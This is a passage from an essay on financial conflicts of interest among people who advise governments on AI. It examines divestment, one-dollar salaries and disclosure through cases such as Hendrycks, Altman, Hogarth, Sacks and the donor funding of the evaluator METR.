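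The same problem limits fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests ahead of one's own. In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers concluded that eliminating conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by about one percentage point a year. The Department of Labor issued a rule in 2016 that imposed the duty on people who advise on those accounts, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. Linnainmaa and colleagues think such rules would save clients less than policymakers hope. An adviser who believes that expensive funds are better can recommend them and still think they have met the duty.

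Comparing what the same person tells different audiences can help distinguish sincere from strategic error. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) did this in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* for stock analysts, who publish both ratings and earnings forecasts. An analyst who is sincerely too hopeful about a company should be too hopeful in both, but one who inflates ratings to encourage small investors to buy has no such reason to inflate the forecasts. Legislative staff could similarly compare an AI company's testimony about risk with what it tells its investors, who can sue if it misleads them.

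### Selling shares to hold public office

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular government matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. An official with a conflict can step aside, sell the asset or ask for a waiver, such as those the FDA grants to some committee members. The statute also covers outside experts who serve the executive branch part-time, even without pay. It doesn't cover members of Congress or private citizens who advise a senator's office.

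The statute also applies only to a "particular matter", meaning one that concerns specific parties or an identifiable group, such as the companies in one industry. An official who owns shares in an AI company would clearly have to stay out of a contract with that company. The broader the policy, the less likely the statute is to apply, even though a broad AI law could affect the value of the shares far more than a single contract.

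People whose shares have risen a lot can owe substantial capital gains tax when they sell. Federal law therefore offers officials a certificate of divestiture. If the government certifies that a sale is reasonably necessary to avoid a conflict, the official can postpone the tax by putting the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. Part-time outside experts and private advisers to a legislature cannot use this provision. An engineer who sold $1 million of start-up shares that had cost almost nothing might owe around $200,000 in federal tax, which is a strong reason to disclose the shares and keep them.

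Officials sometimes propose a blind trust instead, in which an independent trustee manages their investments without telling them what it buys or sells. The official still knows which assets went into the trust, so federal ethics rules continue to treat those assets as the official's own interest until the trustee has sold them or they have become almost worthless. A trustee can replace shares in a large public company within days, but a founder's stake in a private AI company may have no ready buyer, so the founder could know for years what the trust holds.

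The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took a simpler approach in 2022, after a scandal over senior officials' trading during the pandemic. Its new rules bar senior officials from buying individual stocks or holding individual bonds. They must give 45 days' notice before buying or selling the investments they may still own, hold them for at least a year, and not trade during periods of heightened financial stress. Nobody has to decide whether a particular stock conflicts with a particular decision. A similar rule for witnesses could spare legislators from judging which ones are too conflicted to be heard.

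Such a rule still lets officials keep diversified funds. That is usually a good compromise, because one decision rarely moves an index by much. But companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft now make up a large part of broad US stock funds, so an adviser who owns only an index fund still has some financial interest in how the government treats AI.

There is very little direct evidence on whether any of these rules improves officials' judgement. Researchers who compare lawmakers' shareholdings with their votes face the same difficulty as those who studied FDA committees, because a correlation does not show that the shares changed the vote. A lawmaker may buy an industry's stock and vote for its bills because they believe in the industry, or because their district has a large chip factory.

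A better test would follow the same officials on similar questions before and after they sold shares, and compare them with colleagues who kept similar ones. The results would still be hard to interpret if officials chose when to sell, since those willing to give up an investment might already have been less attached to it. A new rule forcing everyone to sell by the same deadline would help, but researchers would still need a way to tell good decisions from bad ones.

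The best available substitute evidence comes from people who are not officials. In Sah and Loewenstein's dot game, advisers who refused a conflict gave accurate advice, but they refused it before forming an opinion. The analysts who stayed at the 12 settlement banks are closer to an adviser who sells shares in mid-career, and their bias shrank a great deal but did not disappear at once. Both cases support divestment, but they don't justify treating an adviser as neutral from the day of the sale.

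### What a one-dollar salary leaves in place

Giving up a salary is easier to announce than selling shares, and some chief executives work for one dollar a year. *Why Do Some CEOs Work for a One-Dollar Salary?* (Loureiro, Makhija and Zhang, 2011) suggests that many of them lose nothing, because less visible awards of shares and options kept their total pay similar to that of executives at other companies. The Hustle's *Why some of America's top CEOs take a $1 salary* cites a 2011 study of 50 executives, who on average gave up $610,000 in salary and gained $2 million in equity-based pay.

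*One dollar CEOs* (2020), the published version of the research, is even less favorable. It found that after adopting the one-dollar salary, these companies paid their chief executives more in total than peer companies did and had lower stock returns. The pay gap was smaller at companies that were restructuring, where a chief executive who gives up a salary may really be sharing in the sacrifice.

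Hamm, Jung and Wang take a kinder view. In *Making Sense of One Dollar CEO Salaries* (2015), they studied 93 chief executives who accepted one-dollar salaries between 1993 and 2011. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2015), they favour the explanation that the salary is a signal to investors. They found that companies adopted it for different reasons from those that led others to move pay from salary towards equity, so the practice is not just an extreme form of an ordinary pay package.

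Both accounts could be true of different companies, but neither helps an adviser who wants to look impartial. An executive who takes no salary and holds a lot of stock gains only if the company does, which reassures shareholders about the executive's commitment. Legislators should worry about the same arrangement because it is a large conflict of interest.

During both world wars, US agencies gained experienced managers cheaply by taking on business executives for a dollar a year. Many of these executives kept drawing salaries from their companies, which remained their main source of income. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman criticised the practice during the Second World War because it gave people with company ties influence over the government's dealings with industry. The example illustrates the risk of unpaid service, but it does not show how far the executives' decisions differed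 from those of paid officials.

As in the cheap-talk model, giving up a flat fee leaves the adviser's bias unchanged, because the fee does not depend on the advice. Suppose the engineer turns down $50,000 for a year's work on a bill but keeps $5 million in shares of a testing company, and a strict law would raise their value by a tenth. The engineer still stands to gain $500,000 if the advice leads to a strict law.

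An unpaid adviser can still have financial interests, most obviously shares and options. The adviser may also have an outside employer, hope for a contract or a job once the law has passed, or depend on a donor with AI investments. People who take token salaries or no equity at AI organisations may likewise have other assets or be paid by someone else.

Unpaid posts can also change who applies, because people with no other income can't work for nothing. Those who accept are more likely to be wealthy or to have a grant or an employer who will keep paying them. In AI, much of that money comes from people and companies with a stake in the technology. A legislature that wants an independent adviser may therefore do better to pay a proper salary and require the adviser to give up outside income.

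## AI safety advocates who divested or worked unpaid

People who advise governments on AI have tried most of these remedies in public. Their cases are more useful for finding out which problems remained after each remedy than for judging how much it helped, because nobody knows how listeners would have received the same person without the remedy. If critics repeat a charge after an adviser sells shares, they might have repeated it far more often if the adviser had kept them. Advisers who sold quietly and met no criticism also rarely make the news.

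### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in 2024. The California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes and submit to outside audits. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that makes security tools for AI models, and owned a stake in it.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
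|---|---|
| July 2 | Hendrycks testifies for the bill before a legislative committee |
| July 16 | Gray Swan launches publicly |
| July 17 | Hendrycks denies that Gray Swan plans to sell the audits the bill requires |
| July 19 | The publication Pirate Wires accuses him of a conflict of interest |
| July 25 | Gray Swan announces that he will give up his whole stake and stay as an unpaid adviser |
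| September 29 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes the bill |

Pirate Wires (2024) argued that Hendrycks had helped create a market from which he could profit, and that the lobbying arm had written the bill "in all but name". The arm's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, had described its role as technical advice and said that state senator Scott Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. On either account, Hendrycks's organisation had far more influence over the text than an ordinary witness has.

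Whether the bill would have brought Gray Swan customers is harder to settle. Hendrycks replied that the audits would be like an accounting firm's, checking whether a developer had done what it said it did, and that Gray Swan had no plan to offer them. Pirate Wires objected that such an auditor would need test data, which Gray Swan's product Shade could supply. Gray Swan (2024) then issued a broader denial, saying that it took no position on the bill, would not design products to meet the auditing requirements, and had a business model that did not depend on them.

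Both sides could be right, because a company that stays out of auditing can still win customers when a law makes developers worry more about safety. But Gray Swan wanted to sell to developers of every size, and the bill covered only the largest, so the extra business might have been small. Under the Institute of Medicine's definition, Hendrycks's stake was a conflict of interest whatever he intended, and the disagreement was about how large the conflict was.

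Dan Hendrycks said he was divesting from Gray Swan "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He did so quickly, six days after the article, but 23 days after his testimony. He had helped with the bill and spoken for it while he held the shares, and giving them up could not change that advice. His centre published a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI in May 2023, before the company launched, so the shares are a poor explanation of why he worries about AI. They could still have affected his view of a narrower matter, such as whether a law should require outside audits.

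In November 2024, *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024) still repeated the charge while reporting on his next advisory post, and added that he had promised to divest and continue unpaid. The article left out Gray Swan's denial that it would sell audits. One article is weak evidence, but a divestment is easier to explain in a sentence than an argument about what kind of audit a bill requires. By then the conflict was in his past, which is probably about as much as a late divestment can achieve.

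Supporters cited the same episode as evidence of Hendrycks's integrity. After the veto, the blog Astral Codex Ten reported that he had a reputation for being "incorruptible" because he had given away about $20 million in AI company equity. A footnote corrects this, explaining that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was equity Hendrycks says he turned down in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both valuations are second-hand, and Gray Swan's statement gave no figure. Readers who missed the footnote would have trusted him partly for giving up much more than he did over SB 1047.

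### One dollar a year at xAI

Hendrycks became xAI's safety adviser in 2023. According to Time, he said that he held no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. He said his later post at the data company Scale AI paid $12 a year, also without equity.

The lack of equity is almost the only reason this arrangement reduces the conflict of interest. Chief executives who take a one-dollar salary usually keep shares that can make them rich, but Hendrycks had no shares in xAI. He also seems to have refused them at the outset, like the advisers in Sah and Loewenstein's dot game who turned down the conflict and then gave accurate advice.

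An unpaid adviser can still feel loyal to a company or want to keep access to its founder. xAI supported SB 1047, as Hendrycks did, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. That agreement doesn't show whether either influenced the other, and Astral Codex Ten gives Hendrycks much of the credit for Musk's endorsement.

The xAI terms also did not protect Hendrycks from the Gray Swan charge a year later, because critics had found a company in which he did own shares. The terms still serve as a mark of independence. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), his biography for an official conference in Singapore, describes him as holding the xAI role "independently", with a symbolic salary and no equity. The biography is accurate, but a legislator would also need to know about his other posts and who funds his centre.

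### An opponent whose investors opposed the bill

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and prominent AI researcher, argued in *Fortune* that SB 1047 would badly damage open-source AI. Members of Congress cited her article in a letter opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also cited it and called Li one of the world's top AI thinkers. Li had founded an AI start-up, reportedly worth a billion dollars, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill.

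None of the four remedies appears in this case. A supporter of the bill, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, complained that neither the article nor the congressional statements mentioned the start-up or its investor. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li to a new group advising the state on AI, so the interest had not made him lose confidence in her.

Li's stake doesn't make her argument about open-source AI wrong, just as Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan didn't make him wrong about audits. But anyone who thought Hendrycks had to sell should have wanted Li to include at least a sentence of disclosure. Readers of *Fortune* had less chance to discount her advice than Californian legislators had to discount his after July 19. The difference may have depended more on which of them hostile reporters were investigating than on the size of either stake.

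The bill may have mattered less to investors than both camps assumed. Astral Codex Ten found that when Newsom vetoed the bill, shares of Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, no more than the Nasdaq as a whole. Prediction markets had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, so the veto should have raised share prices by about a third of what the law would have cost these companies. If the law would have cut their value by 3%, for example, their shares should have gained about 1% more than the market.

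Ordinary daily share price movements could hide a smaller effect, and private start-ups like Li's have no daily price. Still, the comparison suggests that owning shares in the largest AI companies gave someone only a modest financial reason to oppose SB 1047. A founder whose investors were fighting the bill might have had a stronger reason.

### Sam Altman's "no equity"

In May 2023, Altman advised a Senate subcommittee to license powerful AI models and require independent audits of them. Senator John Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied, "I'm paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI," according to the official U.S. Senate transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Kennedy sounded impressed and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

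*Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that Altman initially chose to hold no equity so that most members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would have no stake in the company. He had not given up equity for the hearing. He also said that he had enough money and got other "selfish" benefits from the job, including influence and an interesting life. His mentor Paul Graham suggested that Altman would do work that didn't make him richer because he probably had enough money and because he liked power. A list of shareholdings would not show these nonfinancial benefits.

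Altman's answer to Kennedy was correct about direct equity but left out an indirect interest. Five weeks after the hearing, Robison reported that Altman stood to gain an "immaterial" amount through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. News Minimalist's *Sam Altman reveals past equity stake in OpenAI contradicting earlier claims* summarises a later TechCrunch report that he had also held, and since sold, a small interest through a fund run by the investment firm Sequoia. OpenAI said the Sequoia investment was minimal and made before he joined full-time.

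These omissions came up in a federal trial in May 2026. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with Altman, was suing him over its conversion into a for-profit company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest in court. He conceded that he had not mentioned it to the Senate, but said people understood what it meant to be a passive owner of venture funds. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether Altman had taken Kennedy for "a very sophisticated investor", according to AIChief's *Sam Altman*, a rewrite of a TechCrunch report. Altman's lawyers complained of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported.

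Molo also showed the court a list of Altman's other holdings. They included stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). That is roughly half of the $4 billion fortune that Forbes attributes to him. If OpenAI's growth brings these companies more business, he can profit from it without owning any OpenAI shares, so "no equity" is a poor answer to whether someone gains from a company's success. The valuation dates from the end of 2025, so it doesn't show what he held when he spoke to Kennedy.

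Altman told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from transactions where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But recusal may have come too late to remove his influence. A few days earlier, the House Oversight Committee (2026) had asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest policies, citing press reports that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest $500 million in the fusion company Helion. He had personally invested $375 million in Helion in 2021, and the deal would have raised the company's value more than sixfold. Some employees reportedly avoided an internal chat channel about the proposal because they worried their comments might end up in court. If the reports are right, employees already knew what their chief executive wanted, whether or not he took part in the final decision.

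It is hard to say how much the Senate answer itself hurt Altman's credibility, because former colleagues testified that he had misled them about other matters. OpenAI's board had also fired him in 2023, saying he had not been candid, though he returned five days later. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman was honest. The House committee's letter concerned Helion and similar deals, not the testimony.

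The answer gave an opponent a short, simple example to use three years later. Altman could have added in 2023 that he had a small indirect interest through a fund, probably without hurting his standing with Kennedy.

### Ian Hogarth's terms

In June 2023, Britain appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its new taskforce on advanced AI. He held shares in Anthropic, in Stability AI, which makes image generators, and in two smaller firms, Conjecture and Lakera. AI companies had promised the taskforce early access to their models for safety research, so he could have overseen tests of models made by companies he partly owned.

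When the UK government announced Ian Hogarth's appointment in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, it said that he would divest. It also praised his "connections across the AI sector", presenting the source of his conflict of interest as a qualification. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, welcomed him as a leading figure in British technology.

Ian Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, according to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). He also sold his shares in the AI company Faculty, although officials considered it outside the taskforce's work. The sale price was the value of the shares in June 2023, when he became chair. If a stake worth £1 million in June had tripled before he found a buyer, he would still have received £1 million. He therefore had no financial reason to favour these companies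 while he was waiting to sell.

Hogarth kept his Stability AI shares but arranged not to profit from them personally. He also promised not to take part in government purchases involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information. He remained a partner at his investment firm, Plural, but recused himself from its decisions about companies within the taskforce's scope. The agreement exempted funds in which he was only a small passive investor, the kind of interest that later embarrassed Altman.

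This is the most complete set of remedies among these cases, and he agreed to it when he started the job. Officials also published enough detail for outsiders to see what he had kept. It isn't possible to tell from the record whether the remedies improved his advice. He had invested in Anthropic before he took the post, and people who sell their shares in a company may still think well of it.

A later British case shows that stepping down may not satisfy critics either. In September 2026, Matt Clifford, who designed the government's AI strategy, resigned as chair of a public research agency because he was joining Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, had raised the conflict the week before. After he resigned, she said that "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Resigning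 ended the overlap between the two jobs, but it could not show whether the prospect of joining Anthropic had affected his conduct as chair.

### David Sacks's waivers

Sacks, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, became the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency under President Trump, and favoured light regulation of both. He was unpaid and part-time, which let him keep working at Craft. *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings by March 2025, at least $85 million of it his own. He also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI.

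The White House granted him two ethics waivers in 2025 for the investments he kept, one for crypto and one for AI. It reasoned that these investments were "not so substantial" as to influence his service, according to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that public documents showed he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

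Kathleen Clark, a law professor specialising in government ethics, called David Sacks's crypto waiver "graft", according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*. She also told Michigan Public that the waivers were a "sham" because they lacked a rigorous and objective analysis. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers asked whether Sacks had served more days than a temporary adviser may. A bill described by Senator Warren's office (2025) would have required an outside ethics agency to agree to the waivers and would have made his financial disclosure public.

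Sacks sold far more than Hendrycks could have, but his critics were not satisfied. Some opposed the administration's policies and might have attacked him whatever he sold. Sacks's critics, unlike Hendrycks's, could also point to a large remaining portfolio in the industry he was advising on. A waiver based on whether an interest is "substantial" also depends on the holder's wealth, a problem the FDA's 5% test shares.

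Hogarth is a closer comparison. British officials asked whether a company fell within his job, and if it did, they required him to sell his stake or give up the gain. The White House itself judged whether Sacks's remaining investments were big enough to sway him. Unpaid status had little bearing on either test. By July 2026 Sacks had left that post and was co-chairing the president's council of science advisers, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical profile by a watchdog group.

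### Why private shares are hard to give up

Selling shares in a private company requires a willing buyer and often the company's permission, and the shares have no public market price. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when the two people discussed below had to decide what to do.

Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She later wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI equity, apparently in 2023, to limit any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but opportunities were intermittent. OpenAI also refused to let her donate the shares, give them to another employee or put them in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor later recommends grants.

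As a stopgap, she made a legally binding pledge in September 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. Under such a pledge, a $100 rise in the value of the shares leaves the owner only $20 better off before tax, which removes most of the personal gain without a sale. But a donor who cares about the charity still has some reason to want the shares to do well, since the gift grows with them.

Selling her shares did not end all her ties to OpenAI. She had signed an agreement not to disparage the company, although she says that fear of financial penalties never affected her decisions and that OpenAI has since told her informally that it would release her. In her view, confidentiality agreements and the informal power of AI companies do more to discourage criticism. For instance, a company that dislikes what a researcher says can become less keen to collaborate. An organisation like METR needs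 access to companies' models whether or not its founder owns shares.

Holden Karnofsky had helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and in 2024 he was moving to a policy role with no authority over grants. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through shares owned by his wife, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. One reader suggested that he might be among the people who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether the couple would sell.

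Karnofsky replied that his wife had no current plan to sell all her equity. He said the decision was hers, and that the shares carried voting rights, so selling or donating them could change who controlled the company. He also argued that a sale would make little difference to his conflict, because nobody would consider him impartial while he was married to Anthropic's president. He said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares if it had any effect. He did not expect this to reassure everyone.

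His argument that a sale would not end the conflict, because of the marriage, is persuasive, but a sale would still reduce it. A household that would lose a fortune under a strict law has more at stake than one that would lose a salary. The voting rights are a better reason to keep the shares, at least for people who trust Amodei more than whoever would hold them instead. His claim to be advising against his own interest will not reassure anyone who thinks that strict rules would hurt Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic.

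Karnofsky fully explained his conflict of interest and left readers to discount his views accordingly. He gave them more information than Altman gave Kennedy, because he named the companies, explained how the money would reach him and identified the policy that would cost him most. But he could not tell them how much to discount his views, and readers of a public discussion cannot measure how far a marriage affects someone's judgement.

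Officials can plan for shares that an adviser cannot sell immediately. The UK government's terms for another AI adviser required only "reasonable endeavours" to sell a private holding in Faculty as soon as possible. If the sale came later, the department's most senior civil servant could decide whether the adviser could keep any gain above the shares' value on the day before the appointment began. An adviser who knows in advance that they cannot keep such a gain can hold the shares for years without profiting from a rise in their price.

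## AI safety organisations funded by holders of AI company shares

Beth Barnes sold her OpenAI shares, but her organisation, METR, still needs donors, and some of the largest donors to AI safety were early investors in AI companies. An adviser who owns no shares and takes no money from AI companies can still depend on grants that grow with a company's share price. The adviser can't remove this conflict by divesting, because the funder owns the shares.

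A donor's AI shares can affect the advice of an organisation it funds, because a fall in the share price could shrink the donor's grants. Suppose a foundation keeps half of its wealth in one AI laboratory's shares and gives a small research group $2 million a year. If a strict law cut the share price by a tenth, the foundation would lose 5% of its wealth, and a proportional cut in its grants would cost the group $100,000 a year. That is much less than the founder of an AI company would lose.

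The donor's approval probably matters more than the share price. A foundation that dislikes the group's advice can withdraw the whole $2 million, so the group's director has a reason to consider what the donor wants even if the share price never moves. The donor may not have to pressure anyone, because it can choose groups that already agree with it, as in the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described.

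### Where the money comes from

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. In early 2025 they transferred their stake to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling it, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). The shares would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit. The article describes Moskovitz, who was also a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, as the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits.

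*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the main distributor of nonprofit money for work on AI, and says its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. According to the forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic in January 2025.

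Anthropic and its staff have promised to give away far more. The table's figures come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), which drew on TechCrunch's estimates and Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in November 2026.

| Source | Size | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company | Anthropic owns the fund and has announced no timetable for grants |
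| Employees' pledges | About $23 billion | Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | About $53 billion | Three shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge, one for each that newer staff pledge |
| Founders' pledges | 80% of their shares, or about $112 billion | Not legally binding |

The values for employees and the match are based on a price of $95 a share, and the founders' figure is based on the offer price of $83. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme.

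All of this money depends on the share price. TechCrunch's total, excluding the founders, was $156 billion at $95 a share, so each $1 rise in the price adds about $1.6 billion for charity. The Public Benefit Fund could gain even more from growth, because Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If the baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the next addition would come at about $124.50 a share. It would be about 339 million shares, worth about $42 billion at that price.

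No one yet knows how much of this money will reach AI safety groups. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that nonprofits are already preparing to expand, but the founders have not decided who will receive their money or when. The possibility of a grant could still influence advice, since a group that hopes for one in 2027 has a reason to avoid offending the likely donors in 2026.

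### Does giving shares to charity count as divestment?

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer gain personally when Anthropic's shares rise. Their transfer therefore went further than Barnes's binding pledge to donate most of her OpenAI equity, and much further than the pledges by Anthropic's founders, which are not binding and cover only four-fifths of their shares.

But as with Barnes's pledge, donors who care about the causes still have a reason to want the shares to rise in value. If the couple already meant to give the money away and still influence the grants, the transfer could have left their interest in Anthropic's success almost unchanged.

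The transfer would remove that interest if the nonprofit sold the shares and bought a broad mix of investments, or if people independent of the couple decided how to spend the money. Outsiders can't check either condition without knowing which nonprofit received the shares.

Transferring the shares to a nonprofit might even make grant recipients more dependent on Anthropic's share price. If the shares fell, a couple with a Facebook fortune could make up the loss from their other wealth, but a nonprofit that held mostly Anthropic stock would have to cut its grants.

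Donating shares therefore counts as divestment in the sense that the donors no longer stand to get richer from them, but the donors and the groups they fund may still have an interest in laws that affect the share price.

The usual conflict rules at foundations don't address this problem, because they apply to staff. Open Philanthropy's 2025 policy summary required grant investigators to disclose close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Its lawyers could then bring in an independent reviewer or tell the investigator to step aside. Staff could not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, a rule the foundation has kept since renaming itself Coefficient Giving. They also had to report any gift worth more than $50 that they couldn't politely refuse. The summary contains no rule about the main donors' holdings.

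### METR's funding and conflict policy

METR tests AI models and reviews companies' own accounts of the risks. Its founder, posting on a forum as ElizabethBarnes, wrote that METR has to judge AI companies' increasingly complex arguments that their models are safe. It therefore competes with those companies for staff, which makes it expensive to run.

METR accepts no money from AI companies. It also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. But it accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

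Another evaluator, Apollo Research, takes a different view of payment. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as in larger and better-established industries. Payment for an evaluation is easier to see and value than a donor's shareholding, but it gives the evaluator a reason to please a customer who might come back. METR avoids that conflict by relying on donors, but takes on any conflicts its donors have.

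METR's rule about frontier company employees doesn't cover investors. Its published list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in it. The list doesn't include amounts or the donors' current holdings, so readers can't tell from it how much of METR's budget comes from people who still hold Anthropic shares. But METR could still have a conflict of interest through its funders, even though it refuses company money.

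METR also has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes the policy's test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict of interest among the people working on a risk assessment, and how those people contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

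The test makes METR consider how its conflicts look to an outsider, but METR's own staff have to guess the outsider's answer. The test also measures trust, which can be a poor guide to bias. A serious conflict might pass because it doesn't lower trust, as industry payments didn't lower patients' trust in their doctors in Rose, Sah and colleagues' trial. The wording Bak-Coleman quotes is about staff, so a donor's shares could go unexamined, even though an outsider might care more about them than about one researcher's friendships.

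METR depends on AI companies for tokens and for access to their models and records. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more clearly than the one on dependence, because its work on Anthropic would be much less informative if the company stopped cooperating.

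The terms of access also affect what METR can publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although Anthropic removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The terms were better in November, when METR could at least disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers.

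That may be a good reason, but legislators still cannot check METR's reasoning for themselves. They have to rely more on its judgement, which makes its independence more important.

### The allegations of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier AI companies let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Critics replied within weeks that METR was too close to Anthropic for the job.

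Bass (2026) made the broadest accusation in a post on X on September 14. He called for a congressional investigation and wrote of METR, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll." He argued that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into the Good Ventures Foundation, where its value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. Bass said that the foundation is by far the largest funder of a network that includes METR's funders, and that METR therefore can't risk damaging Anthropic. He also accused the network of funding journalism that exaggerates the dangers of AI. Three days later, Crozier made a related charge about supposedly independent groups.

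Gyges made a narrower case against METR, arguing that its staff would fail the standard normally applied to accountants, who count as conflicted if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges also cited METR's free tokens and the $10 million it received from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving had funded that programme, and Gyges suspected that it had expected the money to reach METR, but acknowledged having no proof.

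METR's own statements confirm some of these claims and contradict one:

| Claim | Source | What METR has published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | Bass | METR has accepted no funding from AI companies |
| METR accepts valuable free tokens | Gyges | METR confirms this |
| METR staff have close social ties to AI company employees | Gyges | METR disclosed strong social ties and an office building it shares with some AI lab staff |
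| Good Ventures money supports METR's funders | Bass | Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on METR's list |
| METR received $10 million through RAND | Gyges | RAND is not on the list |

The last two claims remain open because METR's list is incomplete. METR ends it by thanking "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine money from several donors. The couple also has not confirmed Bass's figure for the Anthropic shares, and their spokesman would not identify the nonprofit that received them. A published list of every large grant, with its original donor, would settle most of the argument about METR.

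Gyges's other objections would apply even if METR had no donors with AI shares, and they are stronger than the claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

In November, Bak-Coleman, who also led the work on industrial selection, mapped ties between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help to create evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded a charity called "Carboniferous Giving", which then funded an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

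The comparison is a fair test of how such funding looks. Many people would distrust Cleaner Futures before reading its work, and Bak-Coleman explicitly counts public perception as part of independence. But the comparison leaves out the important difference that Moskovitz has said Anthropic and its competitors should slow down, while oil investors who fund environmental groups have not usually called for their own companies to stop expanding.

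### Which way the money would push

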